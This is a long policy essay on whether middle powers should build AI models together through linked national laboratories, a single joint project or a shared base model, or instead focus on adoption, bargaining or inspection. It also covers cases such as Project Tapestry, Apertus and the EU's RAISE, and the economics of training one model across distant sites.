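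Several of these groups deal with questions that a treaty would have settled before work began. In September, partners had no finished data agreement to sign, only a version 0.1 list of requirements that the project hoped to turn into an agreement by November. Organisations join Tapestry through a letter of intent. According to the AI Alliance, the non-profit arm that is to host the models was still waiting for the American tax authorities to recognise it as tax-exempt, which matters to anyone planning a large donation.

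Money is a bigger gap. The AI Alliance is seeking more than $100 million and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing (the work of 10,000 AI chips for a year), but those targets cover all its projects, not just Tapestry. Even the full $100 million would be less than 4% of the $2.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for one leading training run in 2027. The donated computing would amount to one chip for every 300 in Leicht's plan. Tapestry's organisers expect to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. They expect to attempt something at frontier scale from the summer of 2027 if they have enough compute, data and capital by then, but their roadmap does not specify the amounts needed.

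At its launch, the AI Alliance promised a board of representatives from its major contributors. It did not explain what makes a contributor major or how the board would vote. A university with a rare dataset and a government with 20,000 chips may disagree on both questions. The organisers say they do not want to spend years designing the perfect institution before any technical work begins. That is reasonable for small experiments, but it postpones the bargaining until the partners have something valuable to divide.

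### One country's model on several countries' machines

Apertus, which Switzerland built as a national model, has got further than Tapestry by attempting less. ETH Zurich and EPFL trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) on the centre's Alps machine in Lugano. CSCS (2026) calls it one of the world's largest fully open language models. Outsiders can download its weights and examine its training data and code. The team released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), and has also made 16 compact models for users with modest hardware (EPFL, *Apertus 1.5*).

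Other countries help to run the model. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility offers a website where anyone can use Apertus, and partners lend it the machines. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, a load-balancing system sends each question to one of the donated clusters, whichever country it is in. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* reports that the partners provided more than 115,000 GPU-hours for September 2025 on 20 clusters in at least five countries, equivalent to about 160 chips running continuously for a month. The partners included national computing centres in Switzerland and Australia, and AI Singapore, whose own model, SEA-LION, runs on the same service. Switzerland and Singapore have separate system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question, according to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025),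 which says each community should decide what its prompt contains.

This arrangement shares access and machines but does not link model builders. The partners help with the cost of serving users and leave the cost of training to Switzerland. It was easy to agree on because a partner that lends a few dozen chips for a month gives away no trade secrets and can stop whenever it likes. The service also involves American companies. Amazon Web Services led the list of partners, although it served the model from Switzerland.

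In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan see the service as a new kind of international cooperation, rooted in shared infrastructure, "not in painstaking negotiations and intricate treaties". Sharing infrastructure can be faster than negotiating a treaty. But they do not think shared access is enough to close the gap with the frontier, and they want a joint laboratory to train base models as the next step.

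### Two proposed clubs

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, wants the EU to start a club of middle powers with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. ECFR's *Capability club*, published before India's AI summit of February 2026, proposes that members first run joint research programmes on new ways to build AI. France and Germany had already announced a Frontier AI Initiative backed by 30 leading researchers, and ECFR hopes other countries will set up similar bodies that work with it. This part of the plan would link model builders, at least in their research.

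Under the rest of the plan, members would pay to use the EU's planned AI gigafactories and would open their own machines to Europeans in return. They would also offer AI to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Because Japan and India prefer light rules, ECFR advises the club to begin with development and leave regulation for later, which should make it easier to recruit members. Brookings does not expect the first gigafactories to operate until about mid-2028, so the exchange of computing will have to wait.

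Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries would pool whatever needs scale, including major training runs, some basic research, computing and testing. Each country would keep control of its applications, its language and the places where it uses AI. The first members would be Japan, South Korea and European countries, and the first project could grow out of Noetra, a Japanese effort to build models for robots and factories, with investment from 44 companies and organisations.

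The most distinctive part of the proposal is joint purchasing. Governments would promise to buy a set share of their AI for uses such as power grids and telecommunications from suppliers in the coalition. Japanese and Korean firms could bid for European contracts, and European firms for Japanese and Korean ones. EU public authorities spend around €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, compared with the €10 billion of public money on offer for the gigafactories. Joint purchasing links buyers and sellers, so it could work even if the laboratories shared no code. Shared training runs, however, need a common budget and somebody in charge, so for those Brookings proposes something close to a single multinational project. It leaves open whether that means a new company, a consortium or several linked ventures, but insists that somebody be responsible for delivery.

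That insistence comes from the failure of Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a federated system for data and cloud computing. Brookings describes years of work on standards and pilot projects, with little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. Gaia-X never produced a European competitor to the large American cloud companies. Tapestry also has scattered authority and uncertain funding, though it has at least run a test and set a date for its first model.

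### The value of several attempts

The economist Richard Nelson made the best theoretical argument for separate laboratories in 1961, in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts*. He reasoned that nobody can reliably tell which design will turn out best at the start of a difficult project, but that a period of work greatly improves the estimates. If that early work costs little compared with the whole project, it can be worth starting several designs and continuing with the most promising. The potential gain is larger when the designs differ more.

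Suppose four countries each run a laboratory, and each laboratory has a 20% chance of building a frontier model. If the chances are independent, meaning that one laboratory's failure makes no difference to the others' prospects, the chance that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 59%. In general, for n laboratories that each have a chance p, it is

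1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose also that a single project with all four budgets would have a 50% chance. These percentages are not measurements, but they show what the argument depends on.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Four independent laboratories, 20% each | 59% |
| One pooled project (assumed) | 50% |
| Four laboratories at 20% each that all succeed or fail together | 20% |
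| Four independent laboratories, 5% each | 19% |

The separate laboratories do better than the pooled project only if each has about a 16% chance of success or more. The choice therefore depends on how far a laboratory's chances fall when it has a quarter of the money. In some fields a clever small team does nearly as well as a large one. But if a frontier model needs more compute than a quarter of the budget can buy, each laboratory's chance could fall to 5% or below, and dividing the money would be a serious mistake.

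The laboratories' independence is just as doubtful. The four would probably read the same papers, use similar methods and buy chips from the same American company. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so even a Japanese project with Japanese data could stall if the US government restricted sales. If there is a one-in-four chance that a common cause makes all four laboratories succeed or fail together, and they are otherwise independent, the 59% drops to 49%.

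Laboratories that exchange staff, data and methods should each have a better chance of success, but they also become more alike and so more likely to make the same mistake. Under Tapestry's design, all the nodes build on one base model, so a serious flaw in it would reach every country. Supporters who want the benefit of independent attempts would do better to have laboratories share tests, safety findings and negative results while each chooses its own approach.

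In the example, each country's own laboratory still fails four times out of five. The 59% chance that at least one laboratory succeeds is useful to all four countries only if the winner shares its model, which a memorandum of understanding rarely obliges it to do. Nelson's strategy also requires somebody to stop the weaker efforts and move money to the best one. A company or a defence ministry can do this with its own projects. Governments with linked national laboratories would find it harder, because a government would have to close its own laboratory and pay for a foreign one.

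AI only partly meets Nelson's condition that early work be cheap. An experiment on a small model costs very little compared with a large training run, which is a reason to have many teams try many ideas. But if Leicht is right about how many chips research needs, four full research programmes would be expensive long before anyone could compare their results.

South Korea offers some practical evidence, because its government supports several domestic consortia that compete to build models. The country produced eight of 2025's notable models, by an official count that Brookings cites, while the United States produced 59 and China 35. Eight is a lot for a country with far fewer resources, though Brookings adds that the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. The evidence therefore shows that competing efforts can produce several decent models, but not yet that one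 of them can reach the frontier.

### Several second-rate models?

The main objection to linked laboratories is that each will be too small to produce anything but second-rate models. Brookings argues that scattered national projects with budgets in the low billions are unlikely to change the balance with the United States and China, and many projects have much less than that. BharatGen won the largest grant in India's model-building programme, worth $112 million according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. That is under a quarter of the estimated cost of training Grok 4 alone, and exchanging researchers with Japan will not make up the difference. BharatGen is supposed to use the grant for a range of models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights. One of its early text models, Param-1, had 2.9 billion, according to India's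 Department of Science and Technology.

The usual reply is that many national uses do not need a frontier model. A public office that wants to sort letters, or a school that needs exercises in a minority language, may care more about cost, privacy and local knowledge. Apertus supports this in part. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that it had passed four million downloads after a year and had found real uses. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* (Petersen) describes one of them, a working product that a non-profit and its partners built in seven weeks. But downloads are a poor measure of use. Some early users had called Apertus "unusable", and Ibrahim also found that weaknesses on key tasks still made it hard for the model to compete.

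Tapestry's organisers reject the reply, arguing that there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance" because people will go on using the better foreign model whatever their government has built. This is probably too strong, since governments decide what their own hospitals and ministries use, and Brookings argues that in power grids, railways and health systems, reliability and legal control can matter more than the model's raw quality. But the organisers' claim does hold for some tasks. A team defending a country's networks against attackers who have the best models cannot easily manage with a model that is a year behind.

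If a task does not require a frontier model, a government may be able to do it with an open model that someone else has already paid to train. A national laboratory then has to justify its cost in other ways, such as by training on data that the country can inspect, serving a language that foreign developers neglect, or keeping skilled people at home.

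## A shared base model, or no joint model at all

A national laboratory that starts from an open model relies on the model's developer, usually American or Chinese, for pre-training and to decide whether there will be a next version. Several countries could instead pre-train a base model together and leave all later work to their own laboratories and firms. Abecassis and colleagues mention pooled pre-training as one way for a partnership to reach the frontier. Others doubt that middle powers should build a joint model at all, and would put the effort into using AI, bargaining for access to it, or inspecting the companies that make it.

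### An Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and others combine their existing AI efforts in a "Public AI Company". The plan is named after the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with American firms. Each country would choose at least one organisation to take part, which could be a private firm such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new public-private partnership.

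| The joint company | Each national organisation |
|---|---|
| Builds the models, above all the pre-training | Adapts them to its language, culture and data |
| Pools computing and expertise | Runs them in data centres at home |
| Sets market strategy, including a shared brand | Deals with citizens and politicians |
| Sets product strategy, with one software interface for customers | Owns and deploys its own post-trained version |

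Pre-training would be a single multinational project, and linked national laboratories would do the rest of the work. For the legal form, Tan and his co-authors consider a full merger, a cooperative like the early Visa card network and a loose federation, and they expect the answer to be "something bespoke". Governments could hold shares, but the brief does not specify how many or what voting rights they would carry.

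The brief proposes a company because its authors think research consortia have the wrong incentives. Public laboratories in Sweden, Singapore and Spain have built models on some of the world's fastest computers, but in the brief's view hardly anyone uses those models. Even Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in mid-2025. The company's managers would therefore follow customers' needs, no country would have a permanent quota of the work, and the company would close in an orderly way if it missed its targets. Diane Coyle, one of the brief's four authors, adds in Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (2025) that governments could contribute partly in forms other than money, such as computer time, promises to buy, or access to public datasets that American firms cannot get.

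In a very small first step, two laboratories would lend a team of ten for three months, with about 100,000 GPU-hours worth some $150,000, to build a first product on existing open models. Partners gave the Apertus service more computing than that for September 2025 alone, so the experiment is affordable. It would show whether two laboratories can work together and whether anybody wants the product, but it would reveal very little about joint pre-training, which is the reason for having the company. This first step therefore does not support the brief's claim that a consortium backed by several middle powers would "immediately become a global contender". Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) described the idea as still in incubation that September.

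### Where a 70% saving would come from

Taylor and Tan make the boldest financial claim for this design. If a joint laboratory pre-trained a family of open base models, they write, participants could move up to 70% of their pre-training money to post-training, distribution and practical uses. They don't show a calculation, but it is easy to work out what the figure requires. If the members now spend S on pre-training between them and the joint model costs J, the share they free is

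1 − J/S

To free 70%, the joint model may cost no more than 30% of what the members spend today.

Suppose four laboratories each spend $100 million. After a 70% saving, they have $120 million left for the joint model, only a fifth more than each was spending alone. To pay for a leading training run at the $2.8 billion projected for 2027 and still free 70%, the members would already have to be spending about $9.3 billion on pre-training. The saving is believable if the group only wants to stop making several similar, modest models. But Taylor and Tan also want it to catch up, which makes the saving unbelievable for a group spending $400 million.

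The claim also assumes that everyone stops pre-training. Mistral would have to give up a skill that sets it apart and rely on a base model that its competitors get too. A laboratory that kept a small pre-training team as insurance would save less. Some of the money could not be redirected anyway, because a university can't spend a grant of supercomputer time on a sales team. Since the base models would be free, a firm outside the coalition could save all of its pre-training money without contributing anything, which is a good reason to stay outside.

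### What the members would still have to agree on

The design removes a lot of bargaining. Japan and France would not need to agree on how a model should discuss their history, which hospitals should use it or what it should cost. Each could launch products on its own schedule and abandon the bad ones. This is an advantage over a project that makes one finished product for everybody when the countries differ mainly in language, law and taste.

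But everything that goes into the base model reaches every member. If one country's copyright law allows training on a set of books and another's does not, the partners must leave the books out or find a legal arrangement that satisfies both. They must also divide the training data among languages. Before pre-training begins, engineers choose the list of word fragments the model reads and writes. A language with few fragments of its own needs more computing to process the same sentence, and this is expensive to correct in post-training.

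The partners also have to agree on release dates. The brief contrasts aircraft, which take decades to develop, with AI models, which companies replace every few months. A firm that has promised customers a new product by a certain date will want the base model on time, while a partner whose language the model still handles badly will want more training. Whichever has the better version of the old model gains from a delay.

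Safety limits are harder still. A national laboratory can post-train its version to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The members would therefore have to decide together what the base model may learn and whether to publish it. Taylor and Tan propose free publication, which is easy to agree on while the models are harmless. But if a later model could help people break into power grids, one member could publish it even if the others objected.

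Splitting the stages also creates a new coordination problem. Post-training teams often find faults that come from the base model, and inside one company they can ask the pre-training team to fix them. Here the request would go to a joint company with several national customers, who may want different fixes. As Leicht noted, post-training is also becoming more expensive, so the shared stage may make up less of the total cost over time.

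Tan and his co-authors know that the consortium must act "with the speed and coherence of a single lab", and that governments will want to favour their own firms. Their remedy is to start with four laboratories instead of twenty. That would help, but if every national company sells its own version under a shared brand, each has a reason to police the others' products, which brings back some of the bargaining that the design had removed.

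### The EU's "CERN for AI" becomes a network

The European Union has had the clearest opportunity to choose between pooling and linking. In July 2024 von der Leyen promised to pool resources as CERN does. But the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the Commission launched in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025, has no new building, and the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) calls it a "virtual institute". According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025), a Commission director described the task as "connecting the dots" between existing scientists.

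The purpose had changed as well as the structure. RAISE is meant to help biologists, climate researchers and historians use AI, and has no mandate to build a general frontier model. Its pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which is less than 0.4% of the €30–35 billion that Juijn and colleagues had wanted for their European CERN for AI.

| Planned spending reported at the launch | € million |
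|---|---|
| Laboratory automation | 32 |
| AI models for fields such as materials science and climate change | 30 |
| Doctoral network | 30 |
| Networks of excellence | 28 |
| Secretariat | 3 |

These items add up to €123 million, which is more than the announced total. Another €600 million from Horizon Europe is to go to the AI gigafactories.

The reception was mixed, mostly because people wanted more. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on the industry, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". Researchers complained that Horizon Europe fixes a project's plan years ahead, and that some of the money might not reach anyone until 2028 or 2029. CFG, the think tank that published the plan by Juijn and colleagues, warned in *the RAISE trilemma* that RAISE could become "everything and nothing at once". It proposed an independent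 institution with a central hub for basic AI research and a network of programmes around it. This would restore the concentrated part of the original idea while keeping the distributed part.

By late 2026 RAISE consisted mainly of grants, websites and pledges. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) reports that an online guide to data, computing and expertise opened on 15 October. At the same time, the Commission invited companies and foundations to contribute models, computer time, software or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that the first pledges came from seven organisations, including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind. Mistral and CERN also announced that they would build what the Commission describes as the largest foundation model in physics. This is a joint model, but a specialised one that a company and a laboratory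 can build without 27 governments having to agree on its data.

The EU has been more willing to pool computing hardware than to develop a joint model. In July 2026 the Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026). In September von der Leyen said that Europe did not have to develop the frontier technology to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (2026) calls this a major shift from the year before.

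The shift was not complete. On 30 November, von der Leyen said that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. She was presenting a plan by Jim Hagemann Snabe, her envoy for industrial AI, to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare a inteligenței* reports that the Commission will review progress in March 2027. The EU is therefore planning for the computing capacity that a joint model would need, but it is putting the use of AI first and is not building a joint frontier laboratory.

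### Four futures, and one in which a joint model pays

Whether that order is sensible depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a grid for thinking about this in October 2026. One axis is the speed of progress at the frontier, and the other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones.

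| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a handful have systems that nobody else can copy. More computing power still makes the models much better, and developers have learned to prevent distillation, in which a weaker model trains on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and gives few foreigners access to the best models. Carnegie recommends that some middle powers hold a position in the supply chain that Washington cannot easily do without, and use it to secure continued access. The Netherlands, for example, makes machines that chipmakers depend on.

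The names of the other cells suggest what matters in each. If cheap models stay close to the best and progress is slow, the countries that use AI well have the advantage. If the gap is small and progress is fast, delay does a country more harm, because competitors everywhere can get the same tools and reorganise around them. If the gap is large and progress is slow, a government has to worry about which tier of access it gets, but it has some time to bargain for a better one.

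Carnegie does not rule out a joint model, but treats pooling as one of several bets. It looks for actions that would help in most scenarios, and its main candidate is building supply-chain leverage. Otherwise, it advises governments to gather information and keep their options open. It also warns against waiting for certainty, since Taiwan would be worse off if it had not bet on semiconductors in the early 1980s.

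The grid makes a joint model look fairly unpromising. If the gap is small, an open model will do and the coalition has wasted most of its money. If the gap is large and progress is fast, members badly need their own model, but they would have to build it while the leading models keep improving and the United States controls the chips. Tiered Access is the only case where the model is worth having and there is time to build it. The Carnegie paper notes that the grid's two axes are not independent, because heavy spending on computing can produce both fast progress and a large gap. Tiered Access is therefore less likely than its quarter of the grid would suggest.

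Builders answer that leverage may fail in exactly the future where Carnegie wants to rely on it. Leicht, who would try bargaining first, puts their case well when he argues that economic interdependence does not constrain an American government that acts on domestic concerns and barely considers its allies. He thinks the dispute depends on whether models just behind the frontier are good enough, whether Washington is reliable and whether the present way of building AI keeps working. He thinks recent evidence on the first two favours the builders.

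Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* suggests other ways to secure access: hosting data centres for frontier companies in exchange for guaranteed use, adopting so much AI that a cut-off would hurt the supplier, and buying shares in the companies. These give the companies a reason to keep serving foreigners, but they offer less protection if a government orders a company to stop, as happened in June.

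Two measurements would help settle the matter: how many months open models take to match the best closed one on the same work, and how often foreign customers receive new models later than American ones. If both increase, the builders' case gets stronger, provided that a coalition can still buy chips. The gap could also widen for political reasons. According to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*, von der Leyen pointed out in November that China had proposed export controls on model weights the month before. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so strict controls would hurt countries that had planned to rely on free models.

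### Using AI instead of building it

*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, by three guest writers, makes a more confident case against building a model. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the piece without endorsing it. The piece argues that for most work, from shipbuilding to health care, a model close to the best is good enough if an organisation integrates it properly into its operations, though some military systems are an exception because a few milliseconds may matter. It concludes that middle powers should stop trying to match the largest models and cooperate on deployment.

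Under the proposal, Britain and Canada would start and allies in Europe and Asia would join later. The two governments would buy AI together, which should lower prices and give them more bargaining power with suppliers. They would also accept common standards and certificates, so that a company approved in one country could sell in the other without being tested again. A joint fund would pay for defence projects that can go into service, and the armed forces would test systems together in exercises. An exchange scheme would move specialists between the two countries.

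This sort of cooperation needs far less agreement than a base model does. The two countries can still buy drones together even if they cannot agree on a common standard for hospital software. But the writers admit that both countries have often failed to turn good research into working systems, and the plan explains how to share the costs of adoption better than it explains why adoption has been slow.

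The builders object that a customer with no alternative has little bargaining power, however large its orders. ECFR gives the example of the United States using its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that countries with joint AI capabilities could get better terms by credibly threatening to switch suppliers. But part of that threat is to switch to open models, which a buyers' club could do without building anything. A joint model adds to the threat only if it is clearly better than the open ones.

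Governments could test who is right before another cut-off by having a health service or a network-defence team run on its fallback model for a week and measuring what gets worse. If the loss is small in most places, as the RUSI writers expect, the money is better spent on buying and adopting AI. Large losses in essential services would justify paying for a guaranteed supply, though the cheapest guarantee might be a stored copy of a good open model.

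### A laboratory or an inspectorate

Some critics oppose a "CERN for AI" because they think the main gap in AI safety is enforcement, not because of its cost. In their view, a laboratory built to catch up with the leading companies would leave those companies free to behave as they do now, while merging them into one cautious project might help but is politically infeasible. Instead of losing time designing a laboratory, they argue, governments should first agree on limits that no developer may cross and then set up an agency to check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites.

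Chatham House, a British think tank, takes a milder position in its assessment of a CERN-like body for safety research. Such a body could give public researchers serious computing power, and treaty status would make it less vulnerable to political pressure than any national laboratory. But it probably wouldn't control the most capable models, so it would depend on companies to reveal how those models work. Its staff might also be too far from the companies to notice new risks early. Chatham House worries that technical fixes could distract from regulation and accountability, and suggests that the IAEA, or the bodies that oversee aviation or assess climate science, may be better examples to follow. It still considers a CERN for AI a credible way to advance parts of safety research.

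People who want to build a joint model have two replies. If their aim is independence from American suppliers, they can say that inspection doesn't solve their problem, because Washington can withdraw even a perfectly inspected American model. Others want a laboratory for safety, and they can say that inspectors need test machines and people who have trained large models, both of which a public laboratory would supply. The second reply is reasonable, but it supports a testing centre much more than a laboratory that tries to lead the field.

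Governments have already begun some of the testing without a joint model. In September 2026 von der Leyen committed the EU to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating and verifying advanced models and on early warning, as Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports. She announced no power to enter a company or stop a training run, so the arrangement falls far short of an inspectorate. A separate laboratory will be hard to justify on safety grounds if companies give these evaluators full access to their models and act on what they find. If companies restrict access, the evaluators will need legal powers, and a joint laboratory without such powers would face the same restrictions.

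## Whether one model can be trained in several countries

Linked laboratories cost more than a single project mainly because each country pays for its own training run. If several laboratories could train one model together, each on its own machines, they could divide the cost of one run and still keep their chips and data at home. Whether this is practical depends on how much distance between the machines slows training and worsens the model, and on whether the laboratories can manage the run without a central authority. The evidence is much better on the first question than on the second.

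### Exchanging updates at every step

In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model. Engineers divide a batch of text among the groups, and each group calculates how the weights should change to predict its own share better. The groups average these changes, apply the average to every copy, and go on to the next batch. Because the copies stay identical, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. The chips have to communicate several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so companies have usually put them all in one data centre.

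Over long distances, exchanging changes to the weights can take longer than calculating them. For a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, a full set of changes takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, and takes 16 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If the chips process a batch in 10 seconds and then wait for the exchange, each step lasts 26 seconds and the chips are idle for more than 60% of the time. If the sites exchange changes only once every 500 steps, they wait 16 seconds for every 5,000 seconds of work, which adds about 0.3% to the training time.

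| Steps between exchanges | Time added, 100-gigabit link | Time added, 10-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160% | 1,600% |
| 10 | 16% | 160% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 16% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 3.2% |

The calculation assumes that the link always runs at full speed, that each site sends the changes once, and that the chips stop working during the exchange. Real systems have to both send and receive, which takes longer, but they can compress the changes or send some of them while the chips keep working.

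Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies similar arithmetic to DeepSeek's V3, a model with 671 billion weights that took about 235,000 updates to train. With a home internet connection at each site, exchanging every update would take 5,000 years. A 100-gigabit link would cut that to about three years, and exchanging once every 500 updates over the same link would cut it to a little over two days.

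### Paying for faster cables

A developer with enough money can keep the ordinary training method and buy a much faster link between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers an extreme case in which a model of 72 trillion weights is trained on 3.7 million AI chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of dedicated fibre. Each training step would take just under five seconds. Epoch AI allowed another quarter of a second for the sites to exchange data, which would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

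The signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Sending the data takes up most of the quarter-second and requires a connection of six petabits (six million gigabits) a second between neighbouring sites. Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Large companies already train single models across several sites, though on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model between two data centres 1,000 km apart, a little more than the distance from Paris to Berlin. A 4,800 km ring could connect sites in several western European countries, so a well-funded European project could probably train one model across them by the ordinary method.

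Training across oceans is much harder. Epoch AI notes that the transatlantic cable MAREA carries 200 terabits a second, a thirtieth of what the hypothetical network it describes would need. Distance also adds delay. A signal would take about 200 milliseconds to travel through a ring of fibre around the world, which would leave almost no time to send the data. A coalition that includes Canada, Japan and Australia would have to exchange updates less often.

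Even on land, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one big campus as long as they can get enough electricity for it. Long links add another thing that can fail. They also make it more complicated to schedule the work and save its progress, and the builders need permits in several places. A single site can also run future training methods that need more communication than today's.

### Exchanging updates every few hundred steps

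Low-communication training means that distant sites exchange updates only occasionally. Arthur Douillard and colleagues published the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of local steps, perhaps 500, without contacting the others. Site k finishes with the weights θₖ.
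3. Each site calculates its total change, θₖ − θ, and sends it out.
4. The sites average the changes and make one outer update to the shared weights:

θ(new) = θ + η × average of (θₖ − θ)

Here η sets the size of the outer update. DiLoCo also carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds, which engineers call momentum.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00. Site A raises it to 1.10 and site B to 1.06, so the average change is +0.08. With η at 1 and no momentum, the next round starts from 1.08. If site B had lowered the weight to 0.90, the two changes would have cancelled out and the next round would have started from 1.00 again. Sites that train alone for longer, or on very different data, risk wasting more work this way.

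Epoch AI reports that Douillard's team could go up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Drawing on later experiments by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight costs as much quality as training with 1.5 times less compute. If the loss keeps growing at the same rate, n nodes need this many times the compute of a single site:

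1.5^(log₈ n)

| Nodes | Compute needed for the same quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 6 |

Epoch AI calculated the figure for 10,000 nodes and calls the extrapolation naive. The method suits governments better than hobbyists because a national data centre can count as one node and use the ordinary method internally.

A training run that costs $2.8 billion at one site would cost about $3.7 billion if four laboratories shared it, or a little over $900 million each. Four separate runs would cost $11.2 billion. Even if the penalty for splitting the run across sites were 90% instead of 30%, the laboratories would save more than half. They would get one model instead of four, however, and the estimate comes from experiments much smaller than a frontier run.

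Low-communication training also reduces the traffic between continents to a level that undersea cables can carry. If the sites in Epoch AI's 72-trillion-weight example shared their weight changes once every 500 steps, they would need roughly 10 terabits a second, about a twentieth of the MAREA cable's capacity.

### The runs so far

Most of the practical experience comes from small companies that train models over the internet. Epoch AI describes these among the largest runs up to December 2025:

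| Run and developer | Size | How the machines shared the work |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion weights | DiLoCo with 100 local steps, and changes compressed to 8 bits per number |
| Protocol Model, Pluralis Research | 8 billion weights | Different machines held different layers of the model |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 40 billion weights | Pre-training over the internet |
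| INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect | 32 billion weights | Over 800 nodes wrote practice answers for post-training |
| Covenant72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion weights | DiLoCo combined with compression that sends only part of each change; still under way that December |

The most detailed figures come from INTELLECT-1, which was trained on a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Its machines worked for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging changes to the model, so the exchanges took up about 16% of the time. A later version of DiLoCo could avoid much of this delay by sending one part of the model while the chips work on the rest.

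Epoch AI estimates that the finished model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which another developer had trained at around the same time with a similar amount of compute. This suggests that training across distant sites did not waste much compute. But this is only one comparison, and both models were weak.

Pluralis's approach is different because no machine has to hold the whole model. The machines must pass intermediate results to one another at every step, but Pluralis found a way to shrink those results up to a hundredfold. Chips also spend a smaller share of their time waiting when the model is larger, because doubling a model's width doubles the amount of data the machines exchange but quadruples the calculation. A coalition might also like this design because a partner that holds only a few layers cannot leave with a working copy.

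None of these runs was close to the frontier. INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Pluralis's model each used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4. The largest active network that Epoch AI found was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The compute used in such runs has been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, these runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030.

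Epoch AI thinks engineers could combine existing techniques to train far larger models over the internet. Its doubts are mainly about hardware, because it does not expect volunteers and small companies to gather enough chips. After looking at the volunteer science project Folding@home and the Bitcoin network, it concluded that today's training networks might grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. This forecast is of little use for estimating how much hardware a coalition of states could gather. Governments would still have to buy the chips, but they can raise money in ways that volunteers cannot.

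A planned European test was closer to their situation. *Joint Proof of Concept*, from the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, describes an attempt to train a model with 32 billion weights across different kinds of supercomputers, with the University of Turin as a partner. EuroHPC JU awarded the project 800,000 node-hours on the LUMI supercomputer over three months from November 2025, equivalent to running about 360 nodes continuously. The sites were to work asynchronously, so fast machines would not have to wait for slow ones.

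### Tapestry's Milestone Zero

On 1 September 2026, the AI Alliance's consortium, Project Tapestry, completed Milestone Zero, the closest thing so far to linked national laboratories training together. Organisations in three countries trained and tuned models at four sites: BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and one site each in Sydney and Virginia. According to the AI Alliance, the sites exchanged only weights, and each site's training data stayed where it was.

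The work consisted of two proofs of concept. BharatGen and Monash ran one of them together, as the AI Alliance announced in October. The plan for the next stage is to go from two nodes to many, which suggests that no single run joined all four sites.

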